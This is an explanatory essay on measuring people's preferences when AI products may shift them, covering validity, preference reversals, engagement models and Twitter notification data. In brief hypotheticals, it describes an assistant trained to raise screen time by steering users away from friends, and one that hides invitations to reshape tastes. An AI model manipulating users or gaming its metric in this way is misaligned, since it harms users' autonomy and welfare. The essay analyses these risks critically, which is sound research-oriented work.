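# Measuring what people want when the measurement can change the answer

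## What it means to measure a preference, and how a measurement can be influenced

A preference is a liking for one thing over another. Nobody can observe a preference directly, so people infer it from something they can record. Economists mostly use choices, pollsters use answers to questions, and psychologists use both. Companies that build AI systems now infer preferences on a large scale. They tune recommender systems, which pick the next video or post, on logs of what users click and watch, and they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the replies. These products can also affect what their users want, or at least what they do. Anyone who asks whether an AI system serves people's preferences, or has changed them, therefore has to check whether the data reflect a preference at all and whether something influenced the data.

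Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for a study. Researchers pick 500 of them at random and give them an AI assistant that plans their free time for eight weeks, while the other 500 carry on as before. All 1,000 answer the same question before and after the eight weeks: would you rather spend a free evening alone with a screen or with friends?

The researchers want to know each volunteer's preference between the two kinds of evening. That preference is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The question they ask the volunteers is the instrument, which is whatever produces the recorded data. In other studies it is a click log, an interviewer or a rating screen.

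Researchers make more choices when they measure a preference than they tend to notice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists at least four: the construct, the population it refers to, the observable that stands in for the construct, and the metric for comparing results. In the invented study, the population is people who volunteer to try an AI assistant, not the general public. The observable is a forced choice between two options, so participants can't answer "it depends on the friends". The metric is the share of each group that picks the screen.

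### Reliability and construct validity

Averaging many measurements reduces some errors but not others. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difference using a person's height. Each reading is the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their heights, men more often and by more, so averaging even a million profiles would not remove the exaggeration.

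Reliability, which concerns the scatter, is how far an instrument gives the same result again when the construct has not changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of unreliable ratings of chatbot replies. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Those scores probably don't reflect any preference about greetings.

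The proviso "when the construct has not changed" is hard to check in practice. Jacobs and Wallach point out that adults get shorter as they age, so two different height readings taken years apart don't necessarily mean the ruler is bad. Similarly, if a volunteer answers "friends" in the first week and "screen" in the last, we can't tell from those two answers alone whether she gave one careless answer or changed her mind.

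A reliable instrument can consistently measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something broader. Her ratings will pass every consistency check, but they lack construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading an instrument's scores as measurements of the intended construct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) stresses that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. The same 1,000 answers might be good evidence of what volunteers say to researchers and poor evidence of how they would like to live. Validity also comes in degrees, so "is this question valid?" rarely has a yes or no answer.

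Researchers build the case for validity from several kinds of evidence, and most of the later arguments about preference data turn on these:

- Convergent validity is agreement with other, already trusted measures of the same construct. Volunteers who answer "friends" should also tend to put evenings with friends near the top when they rank ten ways of spending an evening.
- Discriminant validity is the absence of agreement that should not be there. If answers follow how tired people were that day more closely than they follow the ranking, the question is largely measuring tiredness.
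- Predictive validity is success in forecasting related things that the instrument did not include. The answers should say something about how volunteers spend later evenings when both options are open to them.

Convergence is the strongest evidence when the methods have little in common. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum, where reliability is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a thing and validity is agreement between two very different ways. They argued that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In one of their examples, 57 people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses correlated at .64 in interviews (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). This could suggest a general attitude to authority, but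 much of the correlation may have come from the interview itself, because attitude to the boss in the interview correlated at −.10 with attitude to the boss on a checklist of traits.

Two measures of what users of AI products prefer may agree closely because both rest on clicks and so share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem in criminal justice, where different scores for the risk of reoffending would probably agree because the models behind them all count arrests instead of crimes.

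### Engagement, stated preference and endorsed preference

The word "preference" covers several things, which can conflict within one person. Suppose a woman watches short videos every night, usually for longer than she planned. The app logs her viewing time, which is a form of engagement, meaning recorded use such as clicks, minutes and replies. Her stated preference, given in a survey about how she would like to spend her evenings, is to read more. Her endorsed preference is the one she still supports after informed reflection. When she looks at her viewing history and thinks it over, she concludes that she would keep the cooking videos and the ones her sister sends, and would happily lose the rest.

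None of the three is a straightforward substitute for the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply to posts because they are angry, click to find out what something is, and watch addictive videos "out of temptation". Some of the woman's viewing may also be habit, a tendency to repeat an action when a cue such as getting into bed sets it off. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) add a more basic difficulty. An observer who sees only behaviour cannot work out both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it without assuming something about one of them. Three hours of videos could equally mean that the woman loves videos and acts on it, or that she would rather read and keeps failing to.

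Stated preferences have weaknesses too, because people may not be fully truthful and the phrasing of a question can sway them. Endorsed preferences depend on what counts as proper reflection. Franklin and colleagues note that the usual conditions (full information, no pressure, plenty of time) are themselves preferences about how to form preferences, and that some people feel their truest wants emerge in emotional moments. Which of the three a study should respect is disputed. The invented study's question collects a stated preference. The assistant's logs would supply engagement, but nothing in the design so far would show what the volunteers endorse.

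### Three ways to move a score

Suppose a volunteer's recorded answer moves from "friends" to "screen". Her preference may not have changed, in which case the shift is a reporting effect. She may guess that the researchers hope the assistant makes a difference, and answer to please them. Psychologists call the hints that produce such behaviour demand characteristics, and McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust?*, describe participants who adjust their answers to be "good subjects". Cronbach and Meehl mention a direct check, which is to give the same test under the instruction "tell the truth" and again under "make yourself look good to an employer". The more the scores differ, the less researchers can treat them as a description of the person.

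Measuring people can also change them, not just what they report. *Research participation effects* distinguishes inaccurate or self-flattering reports from altered behaviour, thoughts and emotions, which persist after the questionnaire is over. The clearest evidence does not rely on self-report. In *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) reported five field studies. In each, they randomly chose who would take a survey on health or household finances, then used other data to track use of a related product. Being surveyed increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance in the three health studies, but had no detectable effect on borrowing in the two studies of small loans. The researchers suspect that limited attention explains the changes, and that the survey may have reminded people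 of something they already wanted. Showing that a preference changed would therefore take more evidence than a change in behaviour. In the invented study, an example of a changed preference would be a volunteer who had never thought about her free evenings until a researcher asked, and who then came to want something different.

The remaining possibility requires a system that somebody has trained to raise the score. Suppose the company behind the assistant trains it to maximise evenings with a screen, because the company earns money from them. The assistant may then suggest a film on exactly the nights when friends are free. The log will show more screen evenings, although nobody has lied and no survey has influenced anyone. Milli and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they compared randomly sent Twitter notifications with ones that an algorithm had chosen. They warned that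 if engineers had tuned the algorithm for clicks, users might click its picks more for reasons other than value. Such a system may also change the preference itself. Franklin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a recommender shifts behaviour and the new behaviour then shapes what the person likes. This case differs from the others because the training rewards any behaviour that raises the number, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the instrument.

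The remedies differ because each one acts at a different place:

| What moved the score | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| A reporting effect | Anonymous answers, neutral instructions, an interviewer with no tie to the product, comparison with records | Asking more people the same way |
| A real change caused by measuring | Fewer questions, a group that skips the first questionnaire, unobtrusive records | Encouraging honesty, since the answers are already honest |
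| A system rewarded for the score | Keeping at least one measure out of the system's training and judging by that one | Better wording, if the answers still feed the training |

In *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, French, Miles and colleagues (2021) make fourteen recommendations for dealing with changes that measuring causes. One is to hide the readings from participants. People with ordinary pedometers walked more, but people with sealed pedometers, which researchers had told them were "posture monitors", did not. This involves some deception, so French and colleagues want an ethics committee to approve it. They also think the bias from reactions to measurement is often small enough to ignore.

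Training a system with rewards is like coaching a pupil for a test. Cronbach and Meehl recall the rule that a test is still measuring something real if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as her score, but is a poor measure if only the score rises. Applying this rule to the assistant means checking whether anything improves besides the number its developers trained it on.

A remedy for one problem can worsen another. Confidential follow-up interviews may draw out more candid answers, but each added measurement is another chance to change people. Silent logs avoid this, but they are also the data that a commercial system is most likely to have been optimising. A researcher who replaces a questionnaire with a click log may therefore be replacing a small, known bias with a large, unknown one.

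### Why random assignment is not enough

In the invented study, 200 of the 500 people in each group choose the screen at the start. After eight weeks, 260 people in the assistant group (52%) choose it, compared with 210 in the other group (42%).

Because people were assigned at random, the groups differed at the outset only by luck, and luck alone would produce a gap this wide only once or twice in a thousand such studies. This is strong evidence that something about being in the assistant group caused the ten-point difference. We cannot tell from the assignment whether it changed people's preferences, their answers, or both.

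The obvious worry is reporting, because volunteers know whether an assistant is planning their evenings. Drug trials use a dummy pill to hide who is being treated, but McCambridge and colleagues note that such blinding is less available in studies of behaviour, which often have to rely on self-report as well. If people with the assistant feel they ought to sound satisfied with the evenings it planned, their politeness will appear as a difference between the groups, even with random assignment. Volunteers may also have come to understand the question differently, which is a response shift. In *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021) detected response shift in the treated groups of every dataset they re-analysed, though it had only a marginal impact on the trial results.

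The first questionnaire can distort the result more subtly, even though everyone answered it, because it may change the effect of the assistant. Let *b* be the share of people who would choose the screen with neither the assistant nor a first questionnaire, *a* the effect of the assistant on people who skipped the questionnaire, *q* the effect of the questionnaire on people without the assistant, and *i* any extra effect of having both. The assistant group ends at *b* + *a* + *q* + *i* and the comparison group at *b* + *q*, so the difference is *a* + *i*. If the questionnaire set people thinking about their evenings and the assistant then gave them a way to act on those thoughts, *i* might be four of the ten points. A company that released the assistant to people who had never filled in the questionnaire should then expect an effect of six points. Trials normally assume that *i* is zero,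 which McCambridge and colleagues call the additivity assumption and consider untenable in behavioural research.

Measurement can hide an effect as well as inflate one. McCambridge and colleagues cite a trial called AMADEUS-1, which included a group that the researchers never contacted. Compared with that group, people who only completed an assessment changed about as much as people who completed it and also received feedback. A standard trial would have left out the uncontacted group, compared the other two, and found almost no difference between them.

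The gap might even come from the comparison group. Some volunteers will have joined hoping to get the assistant. In their disappointment, they may lose interest in changing anything or find another assistant, and either reaction changes the result that researchers compare with the first group's. Even a truthful answer to a question that everyone understands can reflect circumstances more than taste. After eight weeks of planned evenings with films, a volunteer's friends may have stopped calling, and the volunteer may now have to apologize before spending an evening with them.

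## Deciding which preference the study is about

A volunteer whose friends have stopped calling may sincerely choose to watch a film. That answer is enough for a company forecasting how many films its users will watch, but not for one that wants to know whether its assistant has served her well, because she might much rather have her friends back. Researchers therefore have to decide which preference they want to measure before they choose an instrument. Their options depend partly on an old dispute about whether people have settled preferences before someone asks.

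### Choices as evidence

Economists have traditionally held that people's choices reveal their preferences. Franklin and colleagues trace this idea, called revealed preference, to a 1938 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. In its standard form, it requires a person's preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be transitive, so if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. When choices meet these and a few further conditions, a researcher can summarise them with a utility function, which assigns each option a number, and treat the person as choosing the option with the highest number.

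People make mistakes when they choose, so AI researchers usually add some noise to their models of choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(*βU*(*c*)). *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility, and *β* is how reliably the person picks the better option. If *β* is 0, she chooses at random. If *β* is 1 and one of two options is better by one unit of utility, she picks it about 73% of the time. The model allows for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that are consistently in the same direction.

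The experimental economist Charles Plott defended the approach in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*. He conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but said that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. Past behaviour also predicts future behaviour well. Franklin and colleagues report that recommender systems have largely stopped using people's ratings because ratings were worse at predicting what users would do. This is a good reason to forecast behaviour from click logs, but weak evidence that clicks are a better guide than ratings to what people want, because the two were compared only on how well they predicted behaviour.

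### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known trouble for revealed preference comes from gambling experiments. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews a series that he and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the late 1960s. In one study, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, they offered players pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Amount won | Amount lost otherwise |
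|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips |

The safe bet and the long shot both paid 9 chips on average. Each player first chose between them, and later named the lowest price at which she would sell each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

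Anyone who keeps answering this way can lose money indefinitely. Suppose a player values the safe bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 15, but prefers the safe bet when she has to choose between them. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 15, lets her swap it for the safe bet, and buys that back for 8. She has lost 7 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the same trades.

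Slovic and Lichtenstein had predicted the pattern because they had noticed in earlier work that people's choices depended mostly on the chances of winning and losing, while their prices depended mostly on the sums of money. Someone pricing an attractive bet seems to start from the amount she could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. Later experimenters tested this explanation by replacing the cash prizes with things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

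Many economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. David Grether and Plott listed thirteen possible faults, including that psychologists had run the studies, and designed new experiments to remove them. The reversals persisted even when they paid people for careful answers, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions.

A reversal could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, or that people rank bets differently when they choose than when they price. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations by also offering people an amount of cash between their two prices. For example, a woman might choose the safe bet over the long shot but price the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $8. She then chooses between $6 and each bet. If she takes the long shot over $6, and $6 over the safe bet, her choices run in a circle. If she takes $6 over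 the long shot, her choices are consistent, and her $8 price was too high by the standard of those choices. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and overpricing of the long shot was by far the largest source.

This refutes procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking. But the result is more limited than people sometimes suggest. Most people's choices were consistent with one another. The two bets in the casino pair were also worth the same on average, so they reveal little about cases where one option is plainly better. And Tversky and his co-authors used the word "overpricing" only for the direction of the gap, so it doesn't establish that the choice was right and the price wrong.

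The effect also appears outside gambling. In a study by Julie Irwin and co-authors that Slovic describes, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher money value on the computer. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, especially if the options are important, complex or unfamiliar. The political scientist Philip Converse made a stronger claim, that many survey respondents have no opinion on the question.

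Slovic argues that if people build their answers on the spot, researchers should help them build good ones. He and two co-authors proposed that people who design surveys on the value of the environment should work as architects, "not as archaeologists", taking respondents through each consideration and how much it matters. The drawback is that the designer then influences the answer. Slovic cites a similar worry about doctors, who may help a patient form a preference between treatments but must try not to dominate her.

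### Whether practice uncovers a preference

Plott later offered a more hopeful explanation, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) summarises it as the claim that people have coherent preferences but don't always act on them in unfamiliar tasks. With enough experience and enough at stake, they arrive at stable, considered choices. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) discusses what this would mean for surveys. The anomalies would be errors in what people state, and standard theory could still hold. If the hypothesis is right, a study of an AI assistant should let people use it for a while before asking what they think of it.

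The evidence is mixed on whether experience makes people's choices more consistent. Slovic reports that two research teams finally eliminated preference reversals, in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Preference Discovery* cites an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker in which repetition with feedback reduced another well-known inconsistency, but repetition alone did not. But Sugden and his colleagues found that violations of standard theory often persisted after repeated experience with real money at stake.

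Even when practice works, it's hard to know what people have learned. *Preference Discovery* separates learning about one's own tastes from learning about objective circumstances. A player who has lost her chips to an experimenter has good reason to stop contradicting herself, whether or not she knows which bet she likes. Practice may also create a taste, as a recommender's suggestions can. A volunteer who enjoys solitary film evenings after eight weeks of them may have discovered a taste she already had or acquired a new one, and consistent answers can't distinguish the two.

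Kahneman objected more broadly that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes. People overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, but the same cue helps them judge distances correctly at other times. Likewise, steady choices need explaining as much as reversals do. Plott could reply that this matters less for his purposes, since he saw economics as the study of choices in markets and committees rather than of thought. That is a fair answer for someone forecasting prices, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a user's new habits are good for her.

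### Whether a true preference lies beneath the biases

Some behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and treat that as her real preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification and argue that such a preference may not exist. In one experiment they use as an example, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

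Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They give him perfect self-control, unlimited reasoning ability and every relevant fact, so he knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. They know of no rule of reasoning that determines how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If Joe finds neither option better overall, he can choose whichever is displayed more prominently without making a mistake, so removing his errors would still not give him one preference that holds under both displays.

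They accept that some cases are easy. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has almost certainly made a mistake. We can check her choice against a list of prices, but we have no comparable standard for choosing between cake and fruit, or between an evening with friends and an evening with a screen.

Kahneman disagreed in emails that Sugden later published. He wrote that people often feel one of their conflicting answers represents them better, such as the one they gave when calm. He described an informal study that asked people whether they would buy another ticket if they lost the first, and whether they would still buy a ticket if they lost the same amount in cash. People who heard the lost-ticket question first often switched from not buying to buying once they heard the cash question. People who heard the cash question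 first said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman took this to mean that people trusted their answer to the cash question more. He accepted that some conflicts leave people "dumbfounded", with no sense of which answer is theirs.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer this kind of argument in *'On the Econ within'*. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. If his idea of his true self also changes with the setting, asking him about it doesn't settle which preference is truly his. How often this happens is largely an empirical question, and Kahneman's informal observations are not enough to answer it. A researcher can at least ask the same people in both settings.

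In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) defends purification without assuming a perfect reasoner inside each person. He appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether someone's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasoned her way to them. This may answer the complaint about bad psychology, but it doesn't obviously help with Joe, who could make his attitudes coherent by settling on either cake or fruit.

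Infante and colleagues don't object to what they call regularisation, in which a researcher tidies up inconsistent answers without claiming to have found the person's real preferences. Similarly, an economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one address to a person with two homes, without claiming that it is the person's real home. Another option, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, is to report only the rankings that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change, and to leave the others undecided. This seems the safest default for most studies of AI products, though it may leave the most interesting comparisons without an answer.

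### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own wants, which Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences. Their example is someone with racist instincts who wishes she didn't have them. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A woman who mildly wishes she cared less about cooking videos may still be right to watch them.

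Franklin and colleagues treat preferences about how preferences form as a separate matter. Suppose two volunteers end up liking quiet evenings equally. One tried several kinds of evening and thought about them, while the assistant had been hiding invitations from the other. The second volunteer would probably object if she found out. Franklin and colleagues draw on an argument that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because it keeps people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. By that argument, learning is an acceptable way to change preferences, but induced addiction is not. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they record only people's final preferences, so they also need to record what the system did.

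*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests asking people whether they identify with a preference, or with a change in it, and using the answers to refine judgements about their welfare. This adds information, but people may construct these answers on the spot too, so the answers need the same checks as any others.

### Preferences as evidence about an AI system, not as its goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that AI developers should not treat satisfying preferences as the goal. A preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. One volunteer may choose to see friends because she is lonely, and another because her flat is cold. An assistant that knows only their choices can't predict which would be happy with a video call. Preferences can also be incomplete, as when someone can't rank poverty in a democracy against comfort without political freedom. They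 also adapt to what is available, so a system that aims to satisfy them could succeed by changing them.

They propose instead that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which people would have to agree on. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to her, and refuse to help her harm others. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reach a similar view through a different argument. They argue that societies work despite lasting disagreement about goals because people share a sense of what is appropriate in each setting. They conclude that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should behave differently. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) continues the criticism, objecting that training methods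 treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people misdescribe existing training data. When raters judge how well a chatbot followed instructions, they apply a standard and may not be reporting what they would like for themselves. The distinction affects results. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, but some of them might also say that companies shouldn't offer one.

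Measuring preferences is still necessary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned preferences as a guide for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, and their ideal assistant still has to learn what each user wants. Someone must also find out which standards people agree on, and the wording of that question can sway the answers too. But under this argument, a company should treat a satisfaction score, even a high one, as only one piece of evidence about whether the assistant is doing its job.

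### What to write down before collecting data

A researcher doesn't have to resolve these disputes before starting. She should write down which decision the measure will inform, which kind of preference that decision needs, and what result would show the measure to be wrong. The timing matters because an analyst who has already seen that choices and prices disagree can call whichever she dislikes the biased one. For the company with the evening-planning assistant, the entries might look like this:

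| Decision | Preference it needs | Result that would count against the measure |
|---|---|---|
| How many films to license next month | What users will choose in the circumstances they are in | Forecasts from the logs are no better than last year's average |
| Whether to plan screen evenings by default | A ranking that survives different fair ways of asking | Users choose friends but put a higher price on the screen |
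| Whether the assistant's influence is acceptable | Users' views on how their tastes changed | The same users approve during an evening with the assistant and object the next morning |

For the decision about defaults, the company could randomly split the 1,000 volunteers into two groups of 500. Before the trial begins, it would ask one group to choose between the two evenings and the other what each evening is worth to them in money. It would decide in advance that if the shares favouring the screen differ by ten points or more between the groups, the answers don't support a single ranking. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide with groups of this size. If 40% choose the screen and 60% price it higher, the company can't quote only the 60% just because it earns money from films. It has to publish both figures and find another basis for the default.

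## Reading preferences from clicks, viewing time and choices

Most companies estimate what users want from usage records, without ever asking people to choose between two options or put a price on them. These records cover every user and cost very little to collect.

### From a log to a score

A social media company typically predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, share it or watch its video. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top of the feed. X, formerly Twitter, published new ranking code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, the code still computes scores from a user's history and the probabilities of various actions.

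The weights a feed algorithm gives to different actions are in effect a theory of what people want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) that Twitter's earlier code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and no chance of a like would rank above a post with a 50% chance of a like and no chance of a reply. The score would be the same whether the person replying was delighted or furious. Weights also go out of date. Milli and colleagues point out that watching a video on Twitter presumably meant less once videos began to play automatically.

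Surveys give some idea of how far off these estimates can be. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company asked people who had just watched a short video how well it matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's older rules had identified as good matches, viewers rated only 48.3% as good matches, though the figure depends on which answers on the five-point scale count as a match.

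### When longer sessions leave people worse off

More data of the same kind may not fix this, even if the company has no interest in profit. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. The platform is like a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips but can't tell whether the guest wants more or hopes someone will move the bowl.

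In their model, each user has two selves. Take the woman who watches short videos every night. Her deliberate self decides whether to open the app and has a fair idea of how the session will go. Her impulsive self only reacts to the video in front of her. Four numbers describe a session:

- *v* is the average worth of a video to her deliberate self, for as long as she still wants to watch.
- *W* is what she would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
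- *q* is the chance, after each video, that her deliberate self still wants another.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

The session has two phases. In the first, she watches videos she wants to watch. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and she gains *v* − *W* from each. In the second, she has had enough but can't leave until a video fails to hook her. This phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each one costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

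Utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the utility would be negative, her deliberate self foresees this and doesn't open the app, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and that the company tries out three new ways of choosing videos:

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Average session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 videos | 4 |
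| More cliffhangers | 0.75 | 0.80 | 8 videos | 2 |
| More variety | 0.50 | 0.857 | 8 videos | 6 |
| Even more cliffhangers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 videos | 0 |

With the current feed, she watches five videos she wants and one she doesn't. Adding cliffhangers makes her watch two more unwanted videos, which raises engagement but halves her utility. If the feed adds variety instead, she watches two more videos she wants, and both engagement and utility rise. Either change lengthens her session from six videos to eight, so a company that compares the feeds by session length can't tell which one helped her.

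The last row shows what happens when the company keeps going. She would now watch five wanted videos and nine unwanted ones, which would leave her worse off than if she had stayed away, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. If only moreishness changes, sessions are longest when the user gains nothing from the feed.

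Moreishness can help users up to a point, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better. Suppose each video is worth 2 + *p* instead of 2, and *q* stays at 0.80. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from five videos to six and increases utility from 5 to 6.5, but raising it further to 0.9 lengthens the session to 14 videos and reduces utility to 0.5.

Sessions can also lengthen for a reason unrelated to impulse. Someone may spend longer on a series of padded instructional videos than on one good video because it takes her longer to learn what she came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can differ from the best content only by being more moreish or by holding people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. When no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement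 comes close to maximising utility.

The model proves that session length alone can't settle the matter, but it doesn't show how often real feeds resemble the cliffhanger row. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones, and they say openly that this is a choice of perspective. Infante and colleagues, who doubt that there is a rational agent inside each person, would presumably object. Because the model's users never change, it also leaves out habits that build up over months.

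### Extra data that can separate the cases

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to supplement the log, such as asking people how much they wanted to watch. If the woman says she wanted to watch five videos and the log shows eight, the three unwanted ones imply that *p* is 0.75. But the company shouldn't try to eliminate this gap, because somebody who never opens the app also has no unwanted viewing.

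A company can also count users as well as minutes. Longer sessions among fewer people suggest moreish content, because people with better alternatives have started to stay away. A company that reports only the average session length of active users will miss this. It can also insert a suggested break into the feed. People who are still enjoying themselves will mostly carry on, while those who have had enough can leave, so a rush of departures after breaks is a bad sign. Similarly, if automatic playback increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

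These inferences all depend on the designer's assumptions about how a break or automatic playback affects people. The survey question avoids those assumptions but has the weaknesses of stated preferences.

### Letting one button speak for the rest

Milli and colleagues tried to work out the meaning of each behaviour from data on Twitter's push notifications. They wanted to infer whether a user valued a notification, yes or no. Logs don't record this, so the researchers had to assume the meaning of one behaviour. They assumed that users never press "See less often" on a notification they value. They call pressing this button the anchor, and infer the meaning of all the other behaviours from it.

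A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 1% of all notifications. They press it only on notifications they don't value, so the press rate among those is 2%. Suppose also that the press rate is 0.5% among notifications where people stayed on the tweet for a long time. That is a quarter of 2%, so about a quarter of these notifications are unwanted and people value the rest.

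This calculation fails when a behaviour makes people more likely to press the button for some other reason. People often click on a notification to see what it is, then decide they want fewer like it. If the press rate after a click is 3%, the same arithmetic implies that 150% of those notifications are unwanted. The simplest version of the Twitter model produced impossible values for most behaviours for this reason. Milli and colleagues therefore built a network of which behaviours lead to which, with links from clicking and opening to pressing the button, so that the press rate could depend on whether someone had looked at the notification first. They fitted it using their comparison of random and algorithm-picked notifications, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm-picked ones.

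The final model gave these estimates:

| What the user did | Estimated chance that she valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Followed a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Liked the tweet | 95% |
| Retweeted it | 96% |
| Stayed for more than 20 seconds | 99% |

Using "See less often" as the anchor requires three demanding conditions. Among people whose other behaviour is the same, those who value the notification must press the button at a different rate from those who don't. Pressing it must not lead to any of the other recorded behaviours. And a press must mean the same thing whether or not the person opened the notification first. The assumption that nobody presses the button on something they value is also doubtful, because someone who loves football clips but thinks she watches too many might well press it. Liking would be a worse anchor,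 because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely.

Milli and colleagues describe five kinds of evidence that could support such a measure, and they concentrate on whether the results have the structure that theory predicts. For example, retweets should indicate value more strongly than clicks, and they do. But an earlier version of the network implied that most behaviours made value less likely, so the researchers looked into why and added the missing links. They had a sound reason to add them, because users were more likely to press the button after opening a notification. Still, the sensible order is weaker evidence because the researchers had already revised the model after it produced a strange one.

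The other four kinds would be more informative. Researchers could interview users about why they press each button, and check whether the estimates predict what people say they value in a survey. They could ask whether the platform gives users enough ways to respond for any behavioural measure to work. They could also optimise the feed for the new measure and see whether users complain or leave more often.

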